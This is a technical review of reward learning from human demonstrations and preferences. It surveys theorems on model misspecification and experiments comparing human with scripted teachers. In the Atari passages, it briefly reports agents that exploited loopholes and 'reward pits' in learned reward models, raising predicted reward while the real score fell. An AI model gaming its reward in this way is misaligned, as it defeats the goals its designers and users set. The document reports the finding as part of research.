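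False confidence also affects which tests the learner chooses next. After one missed gap, the expected information from any further test of A against B is at most 0.06 bits, so the learner will probably use its remaining demonstrations on other questions. The maximin rule that Kleine Buening and colleagues use is less vulnerable, because it doesn't predict the person's path and so doesn't particularly favor hidden gaps. But it relies on the same beliefs, and when those beliefs almost rule out A, the calculated regret from acting on B is close to zero.

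Statisticians have begun to design experiments that allow for the model being wrong. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) addresses how errors from a wrong model can grow when the training data differ from the conditions of use, which expected information gain doesn't account for. Abdulsamad and colleagues choose the experiment as though an opponent could distort the model within a fixed limit. Their solution also raises the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1 when the learner updates its beliefs. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that a related approach did about as well as the standard one when the model was right and tended to do better when it was wrong.

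In the gap maze, an α of 0.5 would lower the learner's probability from 99.3% to 92%, and an α of about 0.18 would lower it to the correct 71%. The experimenter has to pick α before seeing any data. A single α also weakens all the evidence equally, including seeing someone go through the gap, which is close to proof of reward A.

### Can a small error do as much damage?

The gap example involves a large error in one place, since the learner assumes a miss rate of 0.7% when the real rate is 40%. Hong and colleagues study what a small error can do. They prove one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one, both about a learner that picks the reward under which the observed actions are most probable. They measure the error in the behaviour model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the real and assumed behaviour are identical.

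By the discouraging theorem, for any environment with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible demonstrator who is as close as you like to the assumed model, in every state and for every reward, but who still misleads the learner. The squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. Each recorded action is the one this demonstrator was most likely to take, so bad luck doesn't explain the error.

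Hong and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. A reward parameter θ near 0 makes low numbers better, and a θ near 1 makes high numbers better. The person has a θ near 0 and behaves as the learner assumes, except that they greatly overrate a very narrow range of numbers around 1. If the recorded choice is 1, the learner infers a θ near 1. The range can be so narrow that the person's overall behaviour hardly changes. This failure occurs only if the bias falls exactly on the recorded actions, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice. The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary gridworlds, where the actions are few and distinct.

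The encouraging theorem puts a limit on the average error:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL divergence]

Here θ* is the true reward parameter, θ̃ is the learner's estimate, and the divergence on the right is an average over the states the person visits. If the model improves, the bound on the reward error shrinks in proportion. The theorem assumes that a single reward fits the data best and that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in θ, meaning that it curves downward at least as much as a parabola whose steepness is set by c.

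With unlimited data, the true reward fits the observed behaviour worse than a perfect model would, by an amount equal to the divergence. The learner's estimate fits at least as well as the true reward. Since the fit drops by at least (c/2) times the squared distance from its peak, the estimate and the true reward can't be farther apart than the bound allows.

The weak point in the argument is the concavity assumption. Hong and colleagues justify it on the grounds that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. But they also found a three-by-three grid where going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so even a sensible person can violate the condition. Taken literally, the condition also fails in any state where the person would do the same thing whatever the reward, which includes most corridors. The short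 argument above needs concavity only on average over the data, which is easier to satisfy.

Environment designers try to make behaviour depend more sharply on the reward, which increases c and tightens the bound. A matched simulator keeps the divergence at zero in every environment, but otherwise the divergence can rise along with c. It is 1.33 at the hidden gap, compared with zero in the open maze. Whether a more revealing environment gives a better estimate depends on which grows faster, c or the divergence.

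Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for people who misjudge how the environment works or who discount the future too heavily, but the constants are very large. With the settings of their gridworlds (five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98), the bound is 75,000 times the error in the person's model of the environment. Their experiments, which used simulated biases and data from ten people, are better evidence that small errors usually have small effects.

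### What unlimited data can fix

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what a learner would conclude from unlimited demonstrations. A learner that assumes Boltzmann behaviour ends up with the right optimal policies even if the person doesn't follow the Boltzmann formula, as long as they take the best actions most often in every state and every other action at least occasionally. So more demonstrations eventually correct the learner's errors when people miss the gap 40% of the time, but not when they never see it. A learner that assumes perfect behaviour does not tolerate such departures from its assumption.

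Ranking all the policies correctly is harder than identifying the best one. It requires the person to be Boltzmann-rational, although the learner can still assume the wrong β. A wrong β is therefore harmless with unlimited demonstrations, but it can cause large errors when there are only three.

All of this assumes that the person and the learner agree about how the environment works and how much to discount the future. A person who doesn't know about the gap is, in effect, planning for a different environment. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even a tiny disagreement about the environment or the discount factor can break the guarantee. The learned reward can end up about 0.5 or more from the true one, on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 means that they rank them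 in opposite ways, and unrelated rewards score about 0.5.

The discount factor shows how this can happen. If we give each square s any number Φ(s) and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, the additions cancel along every path for someone whose discount factor is γ. Their behaviour doesn't change, so the additions can't be detected from demonstrations. At a different discount factor γ′, (γ − γ′)Φ(s′) is left over. If the two factors are 0.99 and 0.98 and Φ is 1,000 on some square, the leftover is 10, which could easily outweigh the real reward.

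The same paper shows that no continuous behaviour model, including the Boltzmann model, is robust to arbitrarily small changes in behaviour. For example, suppose two people both have a β of 1, but one values the detour around the rug 0.01 more than the walk across it and the other values it 0.01 less. The first chooses the detour 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%. They behave almost identically, but the distance between their rewards is 1 because their preferences are opposite.

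These are worst cases, and a single pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee. The people in the last example barely care which path they take, so mistaking one for another does little harm. The discount example needs huge terms hidden in the reward, and a learner that considers only small or simple rewards would be less vulnerable to it. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the rewards in this way, as long as the true reward is still included.

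This largely explains why Skalse and Abate's conclusions are so much more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues' theorem. Hong and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded and that only one fits best, which excludes the hidden terms. Skalse and Abate reply that many rewards usually fit equally well. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since two tiny rewards can be close together yet rank all policies in opposite order.

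*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even with a perfect behaviour model, a reward learned in one environment can be as wrong as possible in another that works slightly differently. Observing the person in several environments can fix this, and Villin and colleagues cite work showing that two sufficiently different ones may be enough. But the person may misunderstand each new environment. Environment design can therefore supply missing information while making the behaviour model less accurate, and only the first effect appears with a matched simulator.

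Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that a learner can't reliably infer both what people want and how they err by looking for the simplest joint explanation of one set of behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a related result that if nothing limits how rewards turn into behaviour, any fixed algorithm will do badly in at least one case. The same problem arises in the gap maze, where three walks past the gap fit both a person who wants B and a person who wants A but never saw the gap. More computation on those three paths can't tell the two apart.

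The experimenter needs evidence other than the demonstrations. *Supervised Reward Inference* describes earlier studies that had people perform tasks with known rewards and used the results to estimate their β or their beliefs about the environment. For the gap maze, it might be enough to ask some volunteers to take the shortest route to a square on the far side of the wall and count how many find the gap.

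## How much is lost when people give the demonstrations?

When people replace a simulated demonstrator, the trained agent may perform worse, or the learner may infer the wrong reward. The method that did best in simulation may also no longer be the best, even if every method still works to some degree.

Published experiments cover some of these losses more fully than others. Most studies that compare human and programmed demonstrators on the same task train a learner to copy behaviour instead of inferring a reward, and they score the learner by its return or success rate. These scores are only indirect evidence about reward learning, because a learner can copy a good demonstration without inferring its purpose, or infer the right reward from a clumsy one. The learner did not design the environment in any of these studies.

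### The same game with two kinds of demonstrator

In the game Lunar Lander, the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft gently on a pad. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, trained agents on 100 demonstrations from a suboptimal PPO policy and on 100 from non-expert people using an Xbox controller. The table gives the agents' average return in game points over three training runs.

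| Method | What it learns | Program's demonstrations | People's demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinSubFI, online version (the paper's own) | Behaviour | 268 | 193 |
| GAIL | Behaviour | 256 | −254 |
| T-REX with hand-built features | A reward, from ranked demonstrations | 195 | −310 |
| Behavioural cloning | Behaviour | 164 | −75 |
| T-REX | A reward, from ranked demonstrations | −171 | −569 |
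| Adversarial IRL | A reward | −416 | −197 |

GAIL, which trains an agent until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's, scored 510 points lower with human demonstrations than with simulated ones. Adversarial IRL, which ED-AIRL builds on, scored 219 points higher with human demonstrations, but its score was still bad.

The people's demonstrations averaged 173 points and the program's averaged 113, so poor play doesn't explain the loss. Shah and colleagues point to the fact that human data often mixes several ways of doing a task and has irregular noise. Some of the loss may have other causes. All the methods used nearly the same training settings, without extensive tuning, and a little more tuning might have made some of them succeed. The paper also specifies the continuous-control version of the game only for the human demonstrations, and a difference between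 versions could account for part of the drop.

Human demonstrations can also lead to better performance. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to move a soda can from one bin to another. Behavioural cloning succeeded 65% of the time when trained on machine-generated recordings, 95% on recordings from one experienced operator, and 86% on recordings from six operators of mixed skill. But the machine recordings came from a reinforcement learning agent at many stages of its training, so they included plenty of poor attempts.

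*SynthDemo-RL* (2026) avoids that objection by keeping only successful synthetic demonstrations and matching them to the human ones in number and starting positions. Robot policies trained to copy the synthetic demonstrations succeeded 57% of the time on average, compared with 98% for policies trained to copy the human ones. The robot arm moved differently in the synthetic demonstrations than when people guided it. When the researchers capped the speed and rotation of the synthetic movements at human levels, the robot's pretrained model predicted them slightly better than the human movements.

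There is therefore no single figure for what is lost. The size of the change, and even its direction, depends on which program the people are compared with. A Boltzmann demonstrator with a chosen β would be another comparison, and none of these three studies used one.

### Pilots who misjudge gravity

Experimenters can check a reward inferred from people's demonstrations if they tell the participants the goal. Lunar Lander works well for this because every player is trying to reach the pad.

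In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) had 12 people play the game with nine possible landing sites. The participants found it very hard. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7, their average response to the statement "I didn't crash" was 1.17. They seemed to play as though gravity were weaker than it was.

Reddy and colleagues model such a player as Boltzmann-rational but mistaken about the game's physics. The player picks actions by the "soft" version of the usual formula, with Q computed from the physics the player imagines. The experimenters already knew the reward, so they searched for the physics that made the players' actions most probable. The best fit was a game that was slower than the real one and had weaker forces.

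They then used the fitted physics to help the players. After each button press, a program worked out where the lander would have gone in the game the player imagined, then chose the action that would take it there in the real game. Players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often (p < 0.0001 for both).

This suggests that the fitted physics captured something real about how people play, but not necessarily a false belief. Someone who understands gravity but reacts slowly would probably produce much the same data. With assistance, the lander moved 30% more slowly and players went from 18 to 84 actions a minute, which would also help a player with slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that people may know the real physics but plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort.

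Reddy and colleagues inferred rewards only from simulated users, not from people. These users moved around a seven-by-seven grid with controls the researchers had scrambled, so pressing "left" might move a user down. Standard IRL learned poor rewards from them, but IRL learned accurate rewards when the researchers first estimated how each user misunderstood the controls. The simulated users gave 1,000 demonstrations per task for that estimate, while each human player gave five per landing site.

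Hong and colleagues tested reward inference on human play in 2022. Ten people played Lunar Lander with the pad in one of three places, and the learner had to infer which. The players again failed to allow for gravity. They often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. A learner that assumed they were competent pilots would tend to infer a pad location too close to where they came down.

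Hong and colleagues pooled the players' recordings, trained a network to imitate them, and used this clone, rather than the recordings themselves, as the "human policy" in the experiment. They gave the learner a series of models of the demonstrator, starting with a near-optimal pilot and mixing in more and more of the clone. As the model approached the clone, the error in the inferred pad location fell, and a small error in the model never produced a large error in the reward. In a second experiment, the learner kept assuming a near-optimal pilot while the demonstrator gradually changed into the clone, and the reward error again stayed small when the mismatch was small.

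The end of the first trend was largely predictable, because once the mixture is all clone, the clone is a matched simulator, although one trained on people. The experiment adds evidence that the trend is smooth up to that point, in line with the more encouraging of Hong and colleagues' two theorems. It provides less evidence about individual people, because pooling blends ten players into one average pilot. All the demonstrations came from the authors' own laboratory and the wider Berkeley AI research group. The pad positions were also fixed in advance, so the trend doesn't show how a learner would fare if it chose the positions itself.

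In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) used people's demonstrations directly for reward inference. Twelve participants showed a real robot arm how to carry a mug across a table. The experimenters told them, and reminded them before each condition, that the arm should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and avoid a laptop and people. The learner already had a fixed set of demonstrations that left one of these aims unclear. It added three new demonstrations from the participant and inferred the reward again with maximum entropy IRL.

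The extra demonstrations made the inferred reward slightly worse unless the robot told participants which aim it was unsure about. The true reward of the paths chosen using the inferred reward fell by 0.018 on a normalized scale when participants had no guidance, and by 0.016 when they first watched the robot try the task. It rose by 0.021 when the robot named the aim. These changes are small, but the two falls are notable because more data from a matched simulator should help on average.

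Merker and colleagues explain the problem with a Boltzmann model that has a separate β for each aim:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ·θᵢ·φᵢ(path))

Here φᵢ measures something the person may care about, such as distance from the laptop. θᵢ is how much it matters to them, and βᵢ is how consistently they attend to it while demonstrating. The probability depends only on the product βᵢθᵢ. A careless path past the laptop could come from someone who doesn't mind (θᵢ = 0) or from someone who minds but was busy keeping the mug level (βᵢ = 0), and the path alone isn't enough to tell which. A learner that assumes the same β for every feature will infer that the person doesn't mind.

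### When the best method changes

A wrong reward is probably the worst of these losses for anyone who has to live with the robot. But a change in how the methods rank matters more to researchers who develop them in simulation, because they use the simulation mainly to decide which method is better.

Research with simulated demonstrators would suffer little if using people instead lowered every method's score equally. In the continuous maze, ED-AIRL scored 71 with designed environments, while learning from randomly chosen ones scored 53. If both scores fell by 20 points with human demonstrators, designing environments would still be worth the effort. But if the designed version lost 30 points and the random version lost 10, random choice would win by 43 to 41, and the simulation would have led researchers to favor the wrong method.

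A changed ranking is also easy to miss. If a method performs badly with people, researchers find out the first time they try it. But they typically compare many versions in simulation and test only the best one with participants. They don't see whether another version would have worked better with people, and if the chosen one does well enough, they may not test the others.

Mandlekar and colleagues' results on the soda can task show how large the change can be. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

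| Method | Machine recordings | One experienced operator | Six operators of mixed skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ (offline reinforcement learning) | 75 | 89 | 63 |
| Behavioural cloning with memory | 69 | 100 | 100 |
| Behavioural cloning | 65 | 95 | 86 |
| IRIS (hierarchical, with some value learning) | 48 | 100 | 93 |
| Hierarchical behavioural cloning | 41 | 100 | 91 |
| CQL (offline reinforcement learning) | 1 | 38 | 22 |

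None of these methods infers a reward. Four of them mainly imitate the recordings, while BCQ and CQL apply reinforcement learning to them and use information about which attempts succeeded. BCQ came first with machine recordings and fifth with both sets of human recordings. A researcher who had only the machine data would have picked BCQ and rejected hierarchical cloning, which did much better with the human recordings.

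The comparison is imperfect because the datasets differed in size and in how their quality varied. The machine data contained 300 recordings from each saved stage of the agent's training, while the human sets contained 200 and 300 in total. To test whether offline reinforcement learning could use mixed human data, Mandlekar and colleagues had one operator record 100 successes and 100 deliberate failures, in which the can ended up outside the bin. BCQ succeeded 45% of the time, against 64% for plain cloning, which treats good and bad attempts alike. BCQ had labels showing which attempts had failed, which should have given it an advantage.

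Part of the explanation may be that a person's next move can depend on what they just did, whereas a Boltzmann demonstrator responds only to the current state. Memory lets a method take earlier moves into account. On the can task, adding memory improved cloning by 4 points with machine recordings and by 14 points with recordings from the six operators.

The machine recordings also covered only the two easiest of the five simulated tasks, because the reinforcement learning agent couldn't solve the others even after substantial tuning. On one of the unsolved tasks, where two arms pass a hammer between them, cloning with memory succeeded 71% of the time with the experienced operator's recordings, while BCQ succeeded 7% of the time. Using a trained policy as the demonstrator limits research to tasks that a program can already do, and the methods may differ most on the tasks it can't.

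In Shah and colleagues' study, the existing methods also ranked differently when people gave the demonstrations. GAIL came first among them with the program's demonstrations but third with people's, behind behavioural cloning and adversarial IRL. The results for the paper's own method are perhaps more useful to developers. Four versions of it scored almost the same with the program's demonstrations, between 266 and 268, but scored 193, 6, −25 and −76 with people's.

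### Smaller choices inside one method

Orsini and colleagues studied design choices in adversarial imitation, the family of methods that includes GAIL. In these methods, a network called a discriminator estimates D, the probability that a given move came from the demonstrator, and the agent earns more reward for moves with a higher D. This reward serves mainly to train the agent. The researchers scored the agent's behaviour on the environment's own reward and didn't test whether the learned reward was correct.

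Two of the tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, had demonstrations from both a human operator and a trained policy. The best formula for turning D into a reward was adversarial IRL's, ln D − ln(1 − D), when the agent imitated the policy, but GAIL's, −ln(1 − D), when it imitated the human.

The two formulas give almost the same reward for convincing moves, about 4.6 when D is 0.99. They differ on unconvincing moves. When D is 0.01, the adversarial IRL formula gives a penalty of 4.6, which grows without limit as D approaches zero, while GAIL's formula gives a reward close to zero. Orsini and colleagues suspect that GAIL's formula helps with human data because the agent can't match a person exactly. For example, a person may sit idle to think, and an agent that can't reproduce such pauses will keep making moves that are recognizably not human.

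Giving the discriminator the demonstrator's actions as well as the states improved results on most tasks with synthetic demonstrations but worsened them with human ones. Spectral normalization, which keeps the discriminator from reacting too strongly to small changes in its input, was among the best options on every task except the two with human data.

There were only two tasks, and their human recordings had peculiarities. The operator could stop whenever the job seemed done, while the agent had to continue for exactly 200 steps. The operator might also stop before the door was fully open, although the environment gave the highest reward for a fully open door. Some of the hammer demonstrations had such low returns that they were probably failures. The rankings may therefore have changed partly because of how these recordings were made, and not only because a human made them.

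Rankings don't always change when people give the demonstrations. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) introduces a copying method that draws on similar moments in the demonstrations, and develops it mostly on demonstrations from trained policies. The researchers then repeated one block-stacking task with human demonstrations. Their method still led, succeeding 60% of the time against 45% for behavioural cloning. But this comparison covered only one task and two methods, and a ranking of two can change in fewer ways than a ranking of six.

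### People who try to teach

Milli and Dragan (2019) provide the closest evidence on rankings in reward inference itself in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* They ask what a robot should assume about a person who knows that the robot is learning and may therefore try to be especially informative.

Suppose a robot doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass, and considers both answers equally likely. If grass is allowed, a person who is just walking to the goal is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass to show that it's allowed. If the person takes the pavement, a robot that expects no teaching becomes 67% sure that grass is forbidden, while one that expects teaching becomes certain. That certainty is unjustified if the person was just walking.

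Milli and Dragan used demonstrations from 60 people recruited online through Mechanical Turk. The data came from an experiment first published in 2016, which Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Showing versus Doing*. Participants crossed a grid to a goal worth 10 points and earned two cents a point. Each of three tile colours was either harmless or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible rewards. One group played only for themselves. The other group knew that a learner would see their demonstration and that the learner's points would count towards their bonus. The robot then had to pick the correct reward from the eight.

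In theory, the robot does best when it correctly assumes that the person is teaching, because no robot can outperform one with a correct model of the person. The rest of the predicted order follows from similar reasoning.

| The robot expects | The person is | Predicted rank | Rank with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Teaching | 1 | 2 |
| No teaching | Teaching | 2 | 1 |
| No teaching | Not teaching | 3 | 3 |
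| Teaching | Not teaching | 4 | 4 |

With real people, the simpler robot did better even when participants were trying to teach. The gap between the top two robots wasn't statistically significant, so the safest reading is that the more sophisticated robot's predicted advantage didn't appear. This was the case even though researchers had fitted its model of teaching to human data, and the model predicted people's actions fairly well. Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach, and that this variation does more harm to a robot that relies on teaching.

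People's efforts to teach helped the simpler robot, which inferred rewards more accurately from participants who were trying to teach than from those who weren't. Ho and colleagues likewise report that standard IRL algorithms benefit when people deliberately demonstrate a task. Participants who were teaching tended to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles more than once. A Boltzmann demonstrator would seldom do this, because it acts only on its own reward.

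Milli and Dragan also tried to improve the sophisticated robot by letting it estimate how much each person was teaching, but this made no difference. They found that a model can predict people's actions better and still lead the robot to worse guesses about the reward. This is compatible with the opposite trend in Hong and colleagues' experiment, where better models gave better rewards, because a bound on the reward error can shrink while the error itself grows, as long as the error stays under the bound. Hong and colleagues also improved their model by mixing in the policy that generated the data. Researchers who work with real people have to write or fit a model without access to that policy, so they need to check the rewards the model infers as well as the actions it predicts.

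## How much is lost when people give preferences or ratings?

Studies of preferences can compare people with programs more directly than studies of demonstrations can. An experimenter can show the same two clips of a robot to a person and to a scripted teacher, train the same learner on each set of answers, and compare the resulting agents. But choosing between clips is easier than demonstrating a task. Someone who can't land a spacecraft can still see which of two landings was gentler, so even if little is lost when people give preferences, much more may be lost when they give demonstrations.

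The scripted teachers in these comparisons make no errors. People might compare better with a noisier program, such as B-Pref's Boltzmann teacher.

### Two thousand people judge a walking robot

The largest of these comparisons comes from Apple. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk or run. After every 20,000 steps of training, the learner picked pairs of clips on which several copies of its reward model disagreed. Fifty people judged each pair after reading a description of the task. They could choose either clip, call a tie or say they couldn't tell, and the majority answer became the label. Each agent received 1,000 labelled pairs, in ten rounds of 100. In all, 2,033 people in 46 countries made about 280,000 judgements.

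The scripted teacher picked whichever clip earned more under the task's built-in reward. The table gives normalized returns, where 1 is the return of an agent trained directly on that reward for the same number of steps.

| Stage of training | Teacher | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round of labels | People | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| After the first round of labels | Scripted | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
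| Average up to the last round (step 190,000) | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Average up to the last round (step 190,000) | Scripted | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Average after the last round (to step 500,000) | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Average after the last round (to step 500,000) | Scripted | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

People's labels gave better results than the scripted teacher's after the first round, and about the same results on average while the questions continued. After the questions stopped, agents trained on people's labels scored 36% lower than those trained on the scripted teacher's labels on standing, and 12% lower on each of the other tasks.

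The first round is the best-controlled comparison, because the agents had all behaved identically until then and both teachers judged the same clips. Metcalf and colleagues think people did better because they sometimes rated two clips as equal. Early clips mostly show a robot flailing. The scripted teacher still preferred one clip every time, however small the difference in reward, and the learner had to fit those distinctions.

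The score of 1.01 on running is less impressive than it looks because running takes a long time to learn. The agent trained on the built-in reward had probably learned little by then either, and the ratio of two poor scores can easily be close to 1. Even the 100 pairs on which people agreed least produced a score of 0.87.

This also weakens Metcalf and colleagues' conclusion that labels needn't match closely for agents to perform alike. They base it on the running task, where the agents performed about equally well even though people and the program gave the same label to only 58% of the pairs, compared with 71% for standing and 75% for walking. But the labels may hardly have mattered on this task at this stage. The program also never called a tie, so every tie that people called counts as a mismatch.

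### Why did people's labels fall behind?

Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the questions became too hard for people. As the robot gets closer to the target behaviour, two clips may look equally good to a person, while the program can still calculate which one earned more reward. In the walking task, people's labels did match the program's less often in the last two rounds, when the agents' scores began to diverge.

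Other results in the paper fit this explanation less well. People agreed with one another more in later rounds, when they should have agreed less if they could no longer tell the clips apart. Fleiss' κ, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. The paper suggests at one point that the questions may have become easier. By the eighth round, agreement was highest on standing, the task with by far the largest loss. People's labels for standing and running also matched the program's slightly more often towards the end.

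Random slips are an unlikely cause, because each label is the majority view of 50 people. If each person independently picks the better clip only 60% of the time, the majority will still pick it about 90% of the time. The errors that remain are mostly ones that many people share. The Boltzmann model cannot represent such shared errors, because at any positive β the clip with the higher reward is always the more likely choice. A large enough crowd of Boltzmann teachers would therefore reproduce the scripted teacher's labels.

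The timing suggests another possible cause. The last labels arrived at step 190,000, and the agents then trained for another 310,000 steps on a reward that nobody corrected. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In three of the nine games, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model kept receiving labels, because they found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the real score fell. If people's labels left more loopholes in the walker's reward than the program's labels did, the gap would open just when the labels stopped. More rounds of labelling might then have narrowed it.

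Keeping only the labels that people agree on doesn't seem to help. After the first round, Metcalf and colleagues trained agents on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement. These agents scored 0.55 on standing and 0.56 on walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for agents trained on randomly chosen pairs. Perhaps the learner learns less from pairs that everyone finds obvious.

### Older results from robots and Atari games

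Earlier comparisons had also found both gains and losses. For *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), contractors read a sentence or two about each task, then compared clips of one or two seconds, usually answering in three to five seconds. On the simulated robots, a human answer was between half as useful and just as useful as a scripted one, depending on the task. On most of the seven Atari games, 5,500 human answers worked as well as, or slightly worse than, 5,500 scripted ones, and often about as well as 3,300 scripted ones.

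Agents learned better from people's answers than from the program's on two tasks. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the instructions asked contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guided the agent better than a similar bonus in the built-in reward. In the racing game Enduro, an agent exploring at random seldom overtakes another car, but people gave it credit for any progress towards overtaking, so it could learn from that. The worst result was on Q*bert, where the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. All the human results are single runs, so luck may explain some of these differences.

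The learner in the 2017 study used a modified Boltzmann model in which people answer at random 10% of the time, because the researchers expected people to make occasional mistakes however obvious the answer was.

Ibarz and colleagues made the same comparison on nine Atari games, using agents that had first learned from human demonstrations. Human labels gave better results than scripted ones only on Beamrider. Results were similar on most games and clearly worse with human labels on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

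One reason is that the annotators tried to encourage the agent, which had worked well on Enduro, by preferring clips where it seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The learned reward then had "reward pits", where the agent could keep collecting reward by repeating useless behaviour.

Some human errors did little harm. In Q*bert, where the agent scores by covering tiles, people's labels didn't capture whether it had covered one tile or two in a short clip. But over 1,000 steps, the reward learned from those labels followed the game score well.

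### Recent studies with fewer labels

Researchers now try to manage with far fewer answers. Muslimani and Taylor propose a method called SDP. Before anyone answers a question, SDP teaches the reward model to give random behaviour the lowest reward. They built it on PEBBLE, an established preference-learning algorithm, and compared the two. Of the 16 participants, seven taught a simulated pendulum to swing upright and 12 taught a cart to swing up a pole, so some did both. The agents received 40 preferences on the pendulum and 48 on the cart.

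SDP significantly outperformed PEBBLE on both tasks, either in final score or in speed of learning. On the cart task, it also performed consistently across human and scripted teachers. The results are encouraging, but Muslimani and Taylor chose the tasks because they need few answers, and 12 of the 16 participants had a background in AI or machine learning. The study found no significant differences by gender, age or education, but a group of 16 could reveal only very large ones.

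In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) train agents with only ten labelled pairs of clips. Their method, VOTP, uses a pretrained video model to find unlabelled clips that resemble the labelled ones, and copies the preferences to thousands of new pairs. The agent then learns from a fixed set of recordings. For the comparison with people, they used existing human labels for the walking and hopping robots and collected new labels for a robot arm from four people outside robotics.

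The scores below are averages over five runs. For the walking and hopping robots, a score of 0 matches a random agent and 100 matches an expert. For the arm, the score is the percentage of successful attempts. The last two columns show the agent's scores on the same recordings with the true reward and with a reward of zero for everything.

| Recordings | Scripted teacher | People | True reward | Zero reward |
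|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 105.7 | 109.3 | 104.5 | 53.6 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 66.3 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 19.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 108.1 | 90.8 | 109.9 | 100.7 |
| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 | 83.2 | 61.0 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 38.4 |
| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 | 65.6 | 46.6 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 81.6 | 54.2 |

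The average falls by 3.1 points, or 4%, when people replace the scripted teacher. All of the net loss comes from the two sets of walker recordings, and people did slightly better on average across the other five.

The 4% loss understates the gap between human and scripted labels. The recordings already contain a lot of good behaviour, so an agent with no information about the reward still averages 54.2. Scripted labels add 24.4 points and human labels add 21.3, so about an eighth of the benefit is lost with human labels. On the walker's medium-expert recordings, human labels led to a lower score than a reward of zero everywhere, though with five runs and such variable scores this could be chance.

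However, the comparison leaves out the hopper's medium-replay recordings, on which people had a clear advantage. Scripted labels worked poorly there with every baseline method, even in large numbers. Luu and colleagues therefore used human labels for these recordings in their main experiments, and their agent scored 91.1, above the 87.5 it scored with the true reward.

Ratings raise a further difficulty because people use scales differently. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked eight people to rate clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a hopping robot, or both. Participants chose how many rating categories to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. A simulated rater sorts clips into categories by total reward, so clips with similar rewards usually get the same rating, but the participants often rated such clips differently.

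The method, R4, uses only the order of a person's rating categories. It takes one clip from each category, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and adjusts the reward model to reduce the squared difference between each clip's rank and its rating. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each participant, so a given rating didn't need to mean the same thing to different people.

Kharyal and colleagues describe the gap between human and simulated ratings as small, and they report it only for the reaching task. R4 still outperformed an older rating method when people gave the ratings, with an average return of 1,410 versus 724 on the hopper. SDP and R4 both kept the advantage they had in simulation, unlike some of the methods for learning from demonstrations. But each was compared with only one other method in the human study, so the ranking had little opportunity to change.

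### Does it matter what people believe about the environment?

A person can share the designer's goal, pay close attention and still give misleading answers because they misunderstand the environment. The Lunar Lander pilots who seemed to misjudge gravity may have been an example, but slow reactions could have produced the same flying. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) ran a randomized experiment that required no physical skill and deliberately changed people's beliefs. The 211 participants were mostly undergraduates at Arizona State University.

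Participants planned routes for Elfie, an elf who has to cross a grid full of holes to reach a cookie. Everyone saw pictures of both grassy and icy ground, and the researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two settings. Some read that the ground was stable and the tiles next to holes were safe, while others read that the ground was slippery and Elfie could slide off the edge. Elfie never carried out a plan, so participants could not find out whether the description was true.

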